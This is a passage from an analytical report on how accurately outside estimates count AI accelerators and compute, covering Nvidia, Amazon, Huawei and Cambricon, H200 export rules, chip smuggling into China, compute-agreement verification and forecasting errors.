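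The estimate of OpenAI's compute provides some evidence that doesn't come from chip sales. The company disclosed that its data-centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted these figures to about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100e. Compute grew faster than power because newer chips do more per watt. An estimate based on the $16 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 is broadly similar.

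The DeepMind interval is much wider in relative terms than SpaceXAI's because Google doesn't publish DeepMind's share of its compute. Google owned about 5 million H100e, but it uses some for its other products and rents some to customers. SpaceXAI's compute was mostly in two well-documented data centres.

The ownership and use of compute can change without any new chips being made. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a site with about 300,000 H100e of compute. That compute now counts as Anthropic's in the data on users but still as SpaceXAI's in the data on owners, so adding Anthropic's compute to SpaceXAI's holdings would count it twice.

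Smuggling also affects the location of chips more than their number. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about 3% of the world's stock but roughly a third of China's. Nvidia's revenue already includes smuggled chips that it sold to buyers elsewhere, so adding them to the world total would count them twice.

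## How the estimates compared with disclosed figures

Companies occasionally publish figures that outsiders have also estimated. The table lists the main cases. A ratio above 1 means the estimate was too high.

| Chips counted | Estimate | Disclosed figure | Ratio | Likely cause of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hoppers outside China, to October 2025 | 4.3 million (Epoch AI) | 4 million | 1.08 | Rounding, or revenue assigned to the wrong chip |
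| Nvidia Blackwells outside China, to October 2025 | 2.54 million (Epoch AI) | 3 million | 0.85 | Prices too high, and perhaps too little revenue assigned to Blackwell |
| Amazon Trainium2s, to the end of 2025 | 2.5 million (Epoch AI) | 1.4 million | 1.8 | Too many chips assumed to be outside two known sites |
| Amazon Trainium2s, 2025 only | 1.1 million (Morgan Stanley) | About 1.1 million, inferred from Amazon's total | 1.0 | – |
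| Nvidia H20s left unsold in April 2025 | 600,000–700,000 (Epoch AI) | $1.9 billion, with no chip count | – | – |
| Cambricon chips, 2025 | 142,000 (Goldman Sachs) | 127,673 | 1.11 | Unknown |
| Cambricon chips, 2025 | 25,000–30,000 (JP Morgan) | 127,673 | 0.2 | Unknown |

Most of the disclosed figures are imprecise too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave round numbers on stage, so his figure of 4 million Hoppers could mean anything from 3.5 to 4.5 million. Amazon's figure of 1.4 million could be off by about 10%, because "landed" is ambiguous. Only Cambricon's annual report gives an exact count.

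Cambricon's accounts also allow a small check on the estimate for 2024. The company said its largest customer, widely assumed to be ByteDance, provided 79.1% of its revenue that year. Outside reports put ByteDance's purchases at about 20,000 Siyuan 590s, which is 80% of the 25,042 that Epoch AI thinks Cambricon sold.

Google, AMD and Huawei have not published comparable counts, so analysts can check estimates of their chips only against other estimates. For example, Epoch AI revised its TPU estimates in January 2026, but nothing Google has disclosed shows whether the revision made them more accurate.

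### Nvidia's Hoppers and Blackwells

Huang gave his totals on 28 October 2025, two days after the last fiscal quarter in Epoch AI's count ended, so the two sets of figures cover almost the same period.

Epoch AI's estimate of 4.3 million Hoppers is close to Huang's figure of 4 million, but only because two larger differences mostly cancel out. Huang said the chips had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI estimated Hopper revenue at $126 billion, which is 26% higher, and its count implies an average price of about $29,300, which is 17% higher. Dividing the higher revenue by the higher price gives a count only 8% above Huang's.

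Rounding may explain some of the revenue gap, and the $126 billion may also include server parts, software and L40s. Epoch AI adds that it may have assigned too little revenue to the A100 and Blackwell. It doubts that L40s could explain most of the gap, since that would require nearly $20 billion in sales.

The Hopper comparison was not a blind test, because Huang spoke more than two months before Epoch AI first released the data. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates that release to 8 January 2026, and Epoch AI's *Changelog* dates the price increase that followed the bug fix to three weeks after the release. Some of the agreement is therefore built in. At Huang's average price, Epoch AI's revenue estimate would have given a count 25% too high.

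Blackwell is a better test because Epoch AI knew the disclosed figure but left its own estimate 15% lower. Rounding can't explain the gap, because Huang's 6 million dies could have been as few as 5.5 million before rounding, while Epoch AI's 2.54 million packages contain only about 5.1 million. Epoch AI also points out that the head of a listed company is more likely to round sales down than up.

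Assigning too much revenue to Hopper would explain only part of the shortfall. The 300,000 extra Hoppers are worth about $8.4 billion at $28,000 each. At the roughly $39,000 that Epoch AI's figures imply for an average Blackwell, that revenue would account for about 210,000 more Blackwells, less than half of the 460,000 shortfall. To reach 3 million, the average Blackwell price would also have to be about 8% lower, at $36,000. That is plausible if Nvidia sold a fair number of B100s and standalone B200s, which are cheaper than the versions whose prices Epoch AI used.

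Epoch AI's estimates for Hopper and Blackwell chips add up to 6.84 million, only 2% below the 7 million Nvidia disclosed. The error is larger in computing power. A Blackwell provides about 2.5 times as much as a Hopper, so the estimate comes to 10.7 million H100 equivalents, 7% below the disclosure's 11.5 million.

### The Trainium2 correction

Amazon's announcement on 5 February 2026 was a real test of Epoch AI's estimate, because Epoch AI had published it four weeks earlier. On 23 March, Epoch AI cut its Trainium2 count from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million.

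The original estimate started from two campuses that Amazon had built for Anthropic under the name Project Rainier. Epoch AI now puts the number of Trainium2s there at the end of 2025 at about 714,000 in New Carlisle, Indiana, and 320,000 in Madison, Mississippi. To get from these sites to Amazon's total, it had to assume what share of all Trainium2s they held:

total = chips at the two sites ÷ the sites' share of all Trainium2s

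The two sites had 1.03 million chips, which is 41% of all Trainium2s if the total was 2.5 million, or 74% if it was 1.4 million, as Amazon reported.

Some of the evidence for a high share was available before January. Amazon had said that its revenue from renting out Trainium2s grew by 150% in the third quarter of 2025, just after the Rainier sites began operating. That growth brought revenue to 2.5 times its earlier level, so 60% of the quarter's revenue was new. SemiAnalysis had also reported that Anthropic was the only large outside user of Trainium2 and needed far more of the chips than Amazon did. Morgan Stanley's February 2025 forecast of 1.1 million chips for that year also suggested a lower total.

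Epoch AI has since set out the calculation with explicit ranges. It assumes that the two sites hold 70–85% of Anthropic's Trainium2s and that Anthropic uses 60–90% of all Trainium2s, so the sites' share of the total is between 42% and 77%. This gives an estimate of 1.9 million chips, with a 90% interval of 1.3–2.7 million. Amazon's figure falls inside the interval, but Epoch AI already knew that figure when it published the new calculation.

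The site counts may also be too high. On Epoch AI's current schedule, Amazon had received about 750,000 Trainium2s by mid-2025, but Epoch AI also estimates that the two sites alone had 750,000 by then. That would leave none for Amazon's other data centres, so at least one of these estimates must be wrong.

The extra 1.1 million chips were a large error in the estimate for Amazon, but they came to about 0.74 million H100e, or only 5% of the worldwide total of 15 million that Epoch AI had announced in January.

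### The H20 write-down

When the US restricted exports of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote down $1.9 billion of inventory. Epoch AI divided this by its estimate of what an H20 costs to make and got 600,000–700,000 chips. Outside estimates of how many chips the restrictions affected gave the same range, and Epoch AI treats the match as support for its cost model.

The implied cost of $2,700–3,200 per chip is reasonable next to Epoch AI's $3,480 for the H200, which has more memory. But Nvidia disclosed only a dollar value, so the match is between two estimates. If the outside analysts also divided the write-down by a modelled cost, the match means only that they used a similar cost. The written-down stock may also have included unfinished chips, which cost less, so the $1.9 billion could represent more chips.

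It is less clear when Nvidia made these chips. Epoch AI assumes that 69% of them were finished in the first quarter of 2025, when Nvidia also sold about 350,000 H20s. If there were 650,000 of these chips in total, Nvidia would have finished about 800,000 H20s that quarter, roughly twice as many as in the quarter before. Nvidia may have increased output that sharply, but the write-down doesn't include production dates.

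### Agreement between methods

The table compares Epoch AI's packaging estimates, which start from chip sales, with the brokers' figures from suppliers. All figures are in thousands of CoWoS wafers. In the last two rows, both brokers' figures are for Broadcom, which makes chips for other customers as well as Google.

| Customer and year | Epoch AI | JP Morgan | Morgan Stanley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2024 | 187 | 192 | 200 |
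| Nvidia, 2025 | 377 | – | 425 |
| AMD, 2024 | 49 | 45 | 40 |
| AMD, 2025 | 55 | 52 | 60 |
| Google, 2024 | 51 | 70 | 68 |
| Google, 2025 | 81 | 96 | 85 |

Most of these figures are within about 20% of each other, which is good agreement for methods based on such different evidence. The growth estimates differ much more. AMD's use of packaging grew by 12% in 2025 according to Epoch AI, 16% according to JP Morgan and 50% according to Morgan Stanley. For Google, Epoch AI's growth estimate is the highest, at 59%, and Morgan Stanley's is the lowest, at 25%.

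Nvidia's disclosure helps explain the gap of 48,000 wafers for 2025. The 460,000 Blackwells missing from Epoch AI's count would have needed about 30,000 wafers, at 16 packages per wafer and a yield of 95%. Adding those wafers brings Epoch AI's figure to 407,000, much closer to Morgan Stanley's. The correction is rough because TSMC packaged some of those chips in late 2024. Morgan Stanley's figure may also include wafers for products other than GPUs.

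The estimates differ most for Google in 2024, where JP Morgan's figure for Broadcom is 19,000 wafers higher than Epoch AI's for TPUs. Meta's chips probably can't explain the whole gap, because even the roughly 240,000 chips that Meta's spending with Broadcom could have bought that year would need only about 8,000 wafers, at 29 packages per wafer. For 2025, the research firm Global Semi Research estimates Google's use at 80,000 wafers, almost the same as Epoch AI's 81,000.

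Comparing demand with supply also tests the estimates. Epoch AI estimates that the four big designers left other customers only 2% of TSMC's packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 1%, or about 1,250 wafers, in the first quarter of 2025. Morgan Stanley assigns smaller customers 55,000 wafers in 2025, an average of nearly 14,000 a quarter. Companies other than TSMC packaged some of those wafers, but the difference still suggests that Epoch AI's estimate for the first quarter of 2025 was too high for demand or too low for supply.

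At 29 packages per wafer, 650,000 unsold H20s would have needed about 23,000 wafers. On Epoch AI's assumptions, nearly half of those wafers entered packaging in the last quarter of 2024, when they took up about a tenth of TSMC's capacity. If Nvidia made the chips a few months earlier or later than Epoch AI assumes, TSMC's packaging lines were less full than they appear.

Memory provides a less convincing check. In the last quarter of 2024, about $2.65 billion of HBM, or 36% of the supply, did not go to the four companies. Epoch AI links this to Chinese stockpiling before the US export controls. But the share had been at least 32% throughout 2024, so only its fall to 15% in the first quarter of 2025 was unusual. Export controls would explain that fall, but so would an error in how Epoch AI assigns memory to quarters.

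### Shared sources

In its *FAQ*, Epoch AI expresses "a fair amount of confidence" in its annual component estimates because they match those of JP Morgan, SemiWiki, TrendForce, Global Semi Research and GFHK. This agreement is weaker support if the analysts rely on the same suppliers or on each other. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens because the brokers don't publish their full methods.

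Epoch AI takes most of its figures for TSMC's total capacity from SemiWiki, then compares its estimate of AMD's share with SemiWiki's own. SemiWiki's 8% of 645,000 wafers is about 52,000, and Epoch AI's estimate is 55,000. The comparison tests Epoch AI's count of AMD's wafers but not the total, because if TSMC really had 20% more capacity, both shares would be too high by the same proportion and would still match.

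Epoch AI similarly uses SemiAnalysis's reports for Nvidia's prices and Trainium2's production schedule, and checks its own count of 3 nm wafers against SemiAnalysis's. That check is fairly independent, because Epoch AI derives its wafer count from TSMC's revenue and doesn't use the prices or production schedule.

Comparing Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's packaging with the brokers' estimates is more useful, because an error in the B200 price would change Epoch AI's figure but not Morgan Stanley's.

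Analysts sometimes disagree widely. UBS expects cloud AI products to take 35% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026, Wallstreetcn reports, while SemiAnalysis expected just under 60%. They may be counting different products, since AI servers also contain CPUs and network switches made on 3 nm. Even so, an estimate of AI chip numbers based on 3 nm wafers would be about 70% higher with SemiAnalysis's share than with UBS's.

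### Forecasts for 2026

Morgan Stanley has made several forecasts for 2026, and its revisions show how quickly such figures change. SemiMedia reported the first forecast, and Wallstreetcn reported the last.

| Date of forecast | CoWoS wafers, all customers | CoWoS wafers, Nvidia | Nvidia accelerators | Of which Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 1,000,000 | 595,000 | 5.4 million | 2.4 million |
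| May 2026 | 1,479,000 | 875,000 | 9.6 million | 2.1 million |
| July 2026 | 1,384,000 | 780,000 | – | – |

The forecast total rose by nearly half in ten months, then fell by 95,000 wafers over the next two months, as did the forecast for Nvidia. Over the whole year, the forecast rose by 31% for Nvidia and 49% for all other companies. UBS's total for 2026 is 1,307,000 wafers, 6% below Morgan Stanley's latest figure, according to Wallstreetcn.

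Between July 2025 and May 2026, the wafer forecast for Nvidia rose by 47% and the chip forecast by 77%. All of the increase in chips came from older models, whose forecast rose from 3 million to 7.5 million, while the forecast for Rubins fell. Rubin packages are larger, so moving wafers to older chips raises the number of chips.

TSMC doesn't publish wafer allocations, so outsiders can't check these forecasts exactly, but they can check them roughly against Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia's data-centre business brought in $271.8 billion in the three quarters to October 2026, and the company's forecast for the quarter to January implies about $121 billion more. If 80% of this is compute revenue and 97% of that is hardware, the hardware revenue would pay for about 7 million chips at the B300's central price of $43,200. The true number is lower if Rubins cost much more. Epoch AI estimates 5.9 million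 for 2026.

By this measure, Morgan Stanley's first forecast of 5.4 million was somewhat low and its May forecast of 9.6 million was much too high. The May figure included about 2 million H200s, which would account for most of the excess. Nvidia sold at most about 40,000 Hoppers to China in the quarter to July. Dropping the 75,000 wafers for H200s would explain most of the July cut, though Wallstreetcn doesn't say which chips Morgan Stanley removed.

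An older JP Morgan forecast was less accurate. TweakTown's *NVIDIA expected to ship 5.2M Blackwell GPUs in 2025* (2025) reports that the bank expected 5.2 million Blackwells in 2025, then 1.8 million Blackwells and 5.7 million Rubins in 2026. Nvidia's disclosed figure of 3 million suggests that it shipped about 3.6 million Blackwell packages in 2025, after adjusting for sales in late 2024 and in the last two months of 2025. The forecast was over 40% too high if JP Morgan was counting packages, and more than a quarter too low if it was counting dies.

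The Rubin forecast failed because the chip came later than JP Morgan expected. Nvidia began shipping Rubin systems only in the quarter from August to October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. The systems brought in $20 billion that quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). At the B300's price, that is at most 460,000 packages. Even if all of the $130 billion that Nvidia expected in the following quarter came from Rubins at that price, it would add only 3 million packages, leaving the total well short of 5.7 million.

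Forecasters had noticed the delay by then. I-Connect007's *Rubin Faces Delays; Blackwell to Drive 70%+ of NVIDIA High-End GPU Shipments* gives a revised forecast for 2026 in which Blackwell makes up over 70% of shipments and Hopper 7%, down from 10%. That leaves less than 23% for Rubin, compared with 76% in JP Morgan's forecast. Morgan Stanley's May figures put Rubin at a similar 22%, but Hopper at 21%.

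Nvidia's own forecasts have been more accurate, though it knows its orders and can influence when it ships. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia expected $20 billion from Rubin systems in their first quarter, and the result matched. Huang's longer-term forecast was $500 billion of sales from Blackwell and Rubin, through 2026 according to NVIDIA (2026). Judging by Nvidia's data-centre revenue, these chips had brought in about $455 billion by the end of October 2026, including networking gear but not Hoppers or H20s. The last two months of the year should take the total to around $530 billion.

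In October 2025, Huang also expected deliveries to reach 20 million GPUs, as Sun reported. If that figure covers the same chips as the $500 billion forecast, he was almost certainly counting dies again, since 20 million packages would have cost only $25,000 each. Ten million packages at $50,000 each, including networking, fits the prices analysts have estimated. In March 2026, Huang raised the sales forecast to at least $1 trillion through 2027. Analysts can eventually check that against Nvidia's accounts, but they will again have to estimate prices to convert it into a number of chips.

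## Whether the estimates are good enough for governance

Governments could use estimates of chip production to set export policy, judge whether controls work, measure smuggling or verify an agreement that limits compute. These uses need very different levels of accuracy. The tolerances in the table are rough judgements.

| Use | What officials need to know | Error they can tolerate | Error in public estimates |
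|---|---|---|---|
| Capping H200 exports | H200s shipped to US customers | A few per cent near the cap | No public count by model and country |
| Protecting US supply | Inputs used per H200, and which are scarce | About 20% for the inputs | 10–15% for the inputs |
| Comparing Huawei with Nvidia | Each company's yearly output | A factor of two or more | A factor of four for Huawei in 2025 |
| Measuring the effect of enforcement | Yearly change in smuggling | Perhaps 25% | A factor of five between the ends of the interval |
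| Finding a hidden cluster of 200,000 H100e | The world's compute stock | Under 1% | About 17% |

### The H200 export rule

Until January 2026, US officials presumed that they would refuse licences to export H200s to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, replaced this presumption in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials now review applications case by case for chips with a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second and a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on, so an H200 scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

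An applicant has to certify, with supporting data, that:

- the exports will not cause "any delay in fulfilling any existing or new orders" from US customers for its advanced chips;
- making the exported chips will not divert foundry capacity, anywhere in the world, from similar or better chips for US users;
- exports to China and Macau will be "no more than 50 percent of the aggregate TPP" of the same chips shipped to US customers.

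The cap is expressed in units in the rule's introduction and in TPP in its legal text, but the two are equivalent for a single model. It is based on all US shipments since the model's launch, so Nvidia could send its entire current output of H200s to China as long as total shipments there stayed within half of what US customers had ever received.

Licence records that became public in November 2026 allow a rough test of the cap. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026), companies applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS approved more than 879,000. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists some of the buyers, including five with approval for 272,000 Nvidia chips between them and four with approval for 300,000 AMD chips.

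To export 272,000 H200s, Nvidia must have shipped at least 544,000 to US customers. It very probably met this threshold, because it had sold about 4 million Hoppers outside China by October 2025. However, no public source shows how many of those were H200s or how many stayed in the United States.

AMD, by contrast, probably could not have exported all 300,000 of its chips without breaching the cap, unless some of the licences were for other models. If they were all MI325Xs, AMD would need US shipments of 600,000. At $10,000 each, the bottom of Epoch AI's price range, those would have brought in $6 billion. AMD earned about $7.2 billion worldwide from its Instinct accelerators in 2025, and by the third quarter it was already switching to the MI350 series. Revenue-based estimates are rough for AMD, but they are good enough to raise the question of whether it could have stayed within the cap.

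The records, dated 11 May, mark the licences "Approved, not shipped". In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November. On that estimate, treating the 272,000 approvals as exports would overstate the total nearly sevenfold.

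### What an exported H200 displaces

Component estimates are more useful for the condition on capacity. One million newly made H200s would take about 36,000 CoWoS wafers, 25,000 logic wafers and 141 million gigabytes of HBM. The same packaging capacity could instead be used for about 550,000 B300s, the logic wafers for about 500,000 and the memory for about 490,000. Each B300 provides about 2.5 H100e, so making a million H200s for China would leave other customers with 1.2–1.4 million fewer H100e. Using Morgan Stanley's lower figures for packages per wafer would change the packaging result by only 6%.

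Estimating how much manufacturing capacity the chips use is therefore easier than deciding whether they displace other chips. Exporting the roughly 700,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly had in stock would take no new capacity. Hopper chips use CoWoS-S packaging, so an H200 made on an idle CoWoS-S line takes no packaging capacity away from Blackwell chips.

H200s still need HBM, which is made by memory companies rather than foundries, and the rule's second condition covers only "foundry capacity". On a literal reading, Nvidia could put scarce HBM into H200s for China and still satisfy that condition. The condition on delayed orders would apply if the shortage held up US customers. By Chen's account, supply met only 70% of demand in Nvidia's July quarter, so almost any new H200 would delay a customer's order, though not necessarily a US customer's.

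BIS can check certifications however it chooses. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed staff to approve sales faster. Congress can use outside estimates to question a certification without relying on the applicant or the agency, but only when the estimates differ from the certification by a large amount.

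### Huawei's output and the case for controls

Kessler's figure of 200,000 Huawei Ascend chips for 2025 and SemiAnalysis's figure of 805,000 seem to support opposite policies. If Huawei can make only 200,000, controls are holding China back, and each imported H200 fills a gap that Chinese companies can't. If it can make about 800,000, Chinese buyers have an alternative, and a ban hurts China less while still reducing Nvidia's sales.

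Officials' and critics' estimates of Huawei's output do not always predict their positions on export controls. Kessler, who gave Congress the low figure, defended H200 sales in January 2026 on other grounds. The Bureau of Industry and Security quoted him as saying that they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis rejected the low figure, but they attributed much of Huawei's output to stockpiled foreign memory and to TSMC dies obtained in violation of the controls. If so, a high total supports stricter enforcement and tighter limits on HBM.

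The total matters less once it is converted to compute. At Epoch AI's rates, 200,000 910Cs provide about 154,000 H100e, and the 800,000 Ascends that Epoch itself estimates provide about 530,000. If the 272,000 Nvidia chips in the licences were all H200s, they would equal 1.8 times Huawei's 2025 output under the low estimate and half of it under the high one. Either way, they would add substantially to China's supply.

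The 3.4 million chips in the export applications also suggest that demand in China far exceeded every published estimate of what Huawei could make in 2025. Applications are only a rough guide to demand, though, because buyers who expect to receive only part of an order may ask for more than they need.

A policymaker choosing between controls needs to know how many chips Huawei could make without foreign parts. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is doubtful, and an error of 100,000 in it could change the case for memory controls more than an error of the same size in Huawei's total.

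### Chips smuggled into China

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Public estimates of the number smuggled have very wide intervals.

CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024. (CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, is a think tank.) Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) compares the CNAS model with its own and with one by the newsletter ChinaTalk:

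| Estimate | Period | Chips (median) | H100e (median) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

For the two years combined, Epoch AI's chip count is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's, but its compute estimate is 47% higher because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips were Blackwells. The agreement between the medians is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate for 2024 and Epoch AI modelled part of its calculation on the CNAS method.

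Most of the uncertainty comes from undiscovered cases. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found between 10% and 80% of the smuggled compute. If 150,000 H100e from known cases reached China, the total would be about 190,000 H100e if 80% had been found, 600,000 at 25%, and 1.5 million at 10%.

The known cases are uncertain too. They add up to about 282,000 H100e, and two of them account for 89% of that. One concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Grunewald reports that Nvidia's audit found about 86,000 of them. The other 50,000 make up almost 40% of the compute in Epoch AI's list. Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all of Megaspeed's chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

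Legal sales are much easier to estimate than smuggling, because they pass through company accounts. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's legal purchases from foreign suppliers at over 460,000 H100e, with an interval of 395,000 to about 570,000. The top of that interval is 1.4 times the bottom, compared with nearly seven times for ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate.

Even the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, 294,000 H100e, is large enough to justify spending more on enforcement. CNAS (2025) argued that BIS had too few resources and that its enforcement budget had fallen in real terms. It also urged policymakers to collect better data on the scale of smuggling. The estimates can't show whether extra spending works, because if enforcement halved smuggling in a year, the old and new quantities could easily both fall inside the same interval.

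Better production estimates would not solve the problem of smuggled chips. The middle estimate of smuggled compute is far smaller than the error in estimates of the world's total stock, so an analyst can't find the missing chips by subtracting known deliveries from total output.

Comparing two sets of official records can be more informative. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that in 2024–25 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from one country, which recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Investigators can use the gap to decide where to look, but it doesn't prove smuggling, since customs offices classify goods differently.

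Counting the chips inside China also misses those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Grunewald thinks smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

### Verifying an agreement to limit compute

If governments agreed to limit the compute available for AI and to declare what they had, one could cheat by leaving out a cluster of 200,000 H100e. That would be one per cent of a stock of 20 million H100e, and about twice what OpenAI was using at the end of 2023. On the assumptions used earlier, the estimate of the stock was uncertain by about 3.3 million H100e in either direction, about 16 times the size of the hidden cluster. An inspector who subtracted the declared total from the estimated total could therefore find a gap of millions of H100e even if every government had told the truth.

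A chip registry would replace this subtraction with a list. The manufacturer would enter each accelerator's serial number when it left the factory, and owners would report every sale, move and retirement. Inspectors could then choose serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If a share *p* of the registered chips is missing, the chance of finding at least one gap in a sample of *n* is:

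1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1% of the chips are missing, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip, however large the stock is. A missing chip is not proof of cheating, because chips fail and records contain mistakes. Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed shows that such questions can take a long time to settle, even when the manufacturer does the checking.

Inspections work best when the owner can't prepare for them. The Chip Security Act, a US bill against chip smuggling, allows "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one way to check exported chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random or at short notice, so an owner could rearrange the evidence before the auditors arrived.

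Sampling can't find chips that never entered the registry, but production reports could help. Foundries would report wafers, memory companies would report HBM stacks and packaging companies would report finished packages. Inspectors would check these figures against the serial numbers issued. Suppose a foundry reported 41,600 good Blackwell dies and the registry listed only 10,000 packages. With two dies per package and 5% packaging losses, there should be nearly 20,000 packages, and someone would have to account for the difference.

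Outside estimates could also help check the chip output that governments declare. An estimate with a 17% error won't reveal a missing 1%, but it should expose a government that declares only half its true output. Changes over time may be easier to check than totals. If an estimate had always been 20% above the declared figure and the gap suddenly grew to 40%, a constant error in the estimate could not explain the increase.

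These checks would be weakest for China, where the estimates are least reliable. An inspector who trusted JP Morgan's 2025 forecast for Cambricon would have accepted a declaration of 30,000 chips, less than a quarter of what the company later reported.

### The case that chips are easy to count

Much of the error in today's estimates comes from companies keeping their figures private, but governments could require them to report those figures. Because the industry has unusually few suppliers, reports from about eight companies, including TSMC and the three main HBM makers, would cover most of the world's output. A single report from TSMC would settle the 19,000-wafer difference between JP Morgan's and Epoch AI's estimates for Broadcom and Google in 2024.

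Required reports would still need auditing. If a foundry's true yield was 65% and it reported 60%, it could hide 8% of its working Blackwell dies, or 3,200 per 1,000 wafers. A report could also give the correct count but the wrong customer. TSMC's records could have been accurate about the number of Ascend dies that Huawei obtained through Sophgo without showing that Huawei would receive them.

China is the largest gap. SMIC and the Chinese memory makers would have to report to the Chinese government, and other countries would depend on it to share the data and admit inspectors. Cambricon already publishes unit counts, but Huawei, the larger producer, does not.

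A registry that started now would also have to deal with the chips already in use, roughly 50 million H100e by the end of 2026. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, those chips would make up about 40% of the stock a year later and 16% after two years. That is a reason to start soon, but 50 million H100e is 250 times the size of the hidden cluster above, so the older chips would need separate declarations and inspections.

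### What companies have to report now

US securities law requires Nvidia and AMD to publish revenue and inventory in dollars, but their filings don't give total chip output. The H200 rule requires applicants to tell BIS how many units of the model they have shipped to US customers, a figure that outside estimates lack. BIS normally keeps such information confidential. The House Foreign Affairs Committee described its November release as the most detailed public disclosure in the history of the export control law.

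A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, or linked group of data centres, that provides more than 12 million TPP of compute to companies based in China and certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H200s, so officials need the operator's own records to apply the threshold. The rule also extends licensing to five more countries, with an exemption for US-based companies if the exporter reports the transactions. Foundries and packaging companies already have to establish who designed certain advanced chips, and the new rule narrows the ways they can show that a chip is not a controlled data-centre product. These requirements produce records about particular customers and shipments, which cannot be added up to give world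 output.

The Chip Security Act would go further by requiring a way to verify where exported chips are. The options include inspections, company attestations and signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Huang's written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), described a system called Fleet Intelligence that Nvidia had already deployed to help detect smuggling, and added that no company could stop smuggling alone.

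The bill was one of three chip-security measures that senators were considering for the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a group of chip export bills for that package on 3 December. In the version that Rehman quotes, the tracking requirement applies to chips exported to, or moved within, foreign countries. Even if Congress passes the bill, the records would therefore omit chips that stay in the United States, and a compute agreement needs a complete registry.

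## Whether the estimates are good enough for forecasting

Forecasters usually want to know when compute will reach a certain amount. The world's compute stock is growing so fast that a 17% error in the estimate of today's total would move most forecasts by only about two months, though an error that size could hide a large undeclared cluster.

### Errors of level and errors of growth

If the stock doubles every *D* months and an analyst overestimates it by a factor of *k*, the forecast date comes too early by:

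shift in months = *D* × log₂ *k*

If an estimate is 1.5 times the true level, a forecast based on it will give a date 4.1 months too early for reaching any given level (7 × log₂ 1.5 = 7 × 0.585), assuming the seven-month doubling time that Epoch AI found for 2022–2025.

| Error in the level | Shift if the stock doubles every 7 months | Shift if it doubles every 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.17 times | 1.6 months | 2.0 months |
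| 1.5 times | 4.1 months | 5.3 months |
| 2 times | 7 months | 9 months |
| 4 times | 14 months | 18 months |

The shift is the same for a one-year forecast as for a five-year one, but an error in the growth rate has a larger effect the further ahead the forecast goes. If the true rate is 2.5-fold a year and the analyst uses 3.3-fold, the forecast will put a tenfold increase 23 months away instead of 30, and a hundredfold increase 46 months away instead of 60.

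A bias in the level distorts the growth rate only if it changes from year to year:

measured growth = true growth × (later bias ÷ earlier bias)

Suppose an estimate is 20% too high one year and 20% too low the next. A true 2.5-fold increase then looks like a 1.7-fold increase, and the doubling time appears to be 16 months instead of nine.

New products can change the bias in an estimate. According to Epoch AI's figures for Broadcom's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, an analyst who kept using the previous quarter's average chip speed would have missed about a third of the growth in compute.

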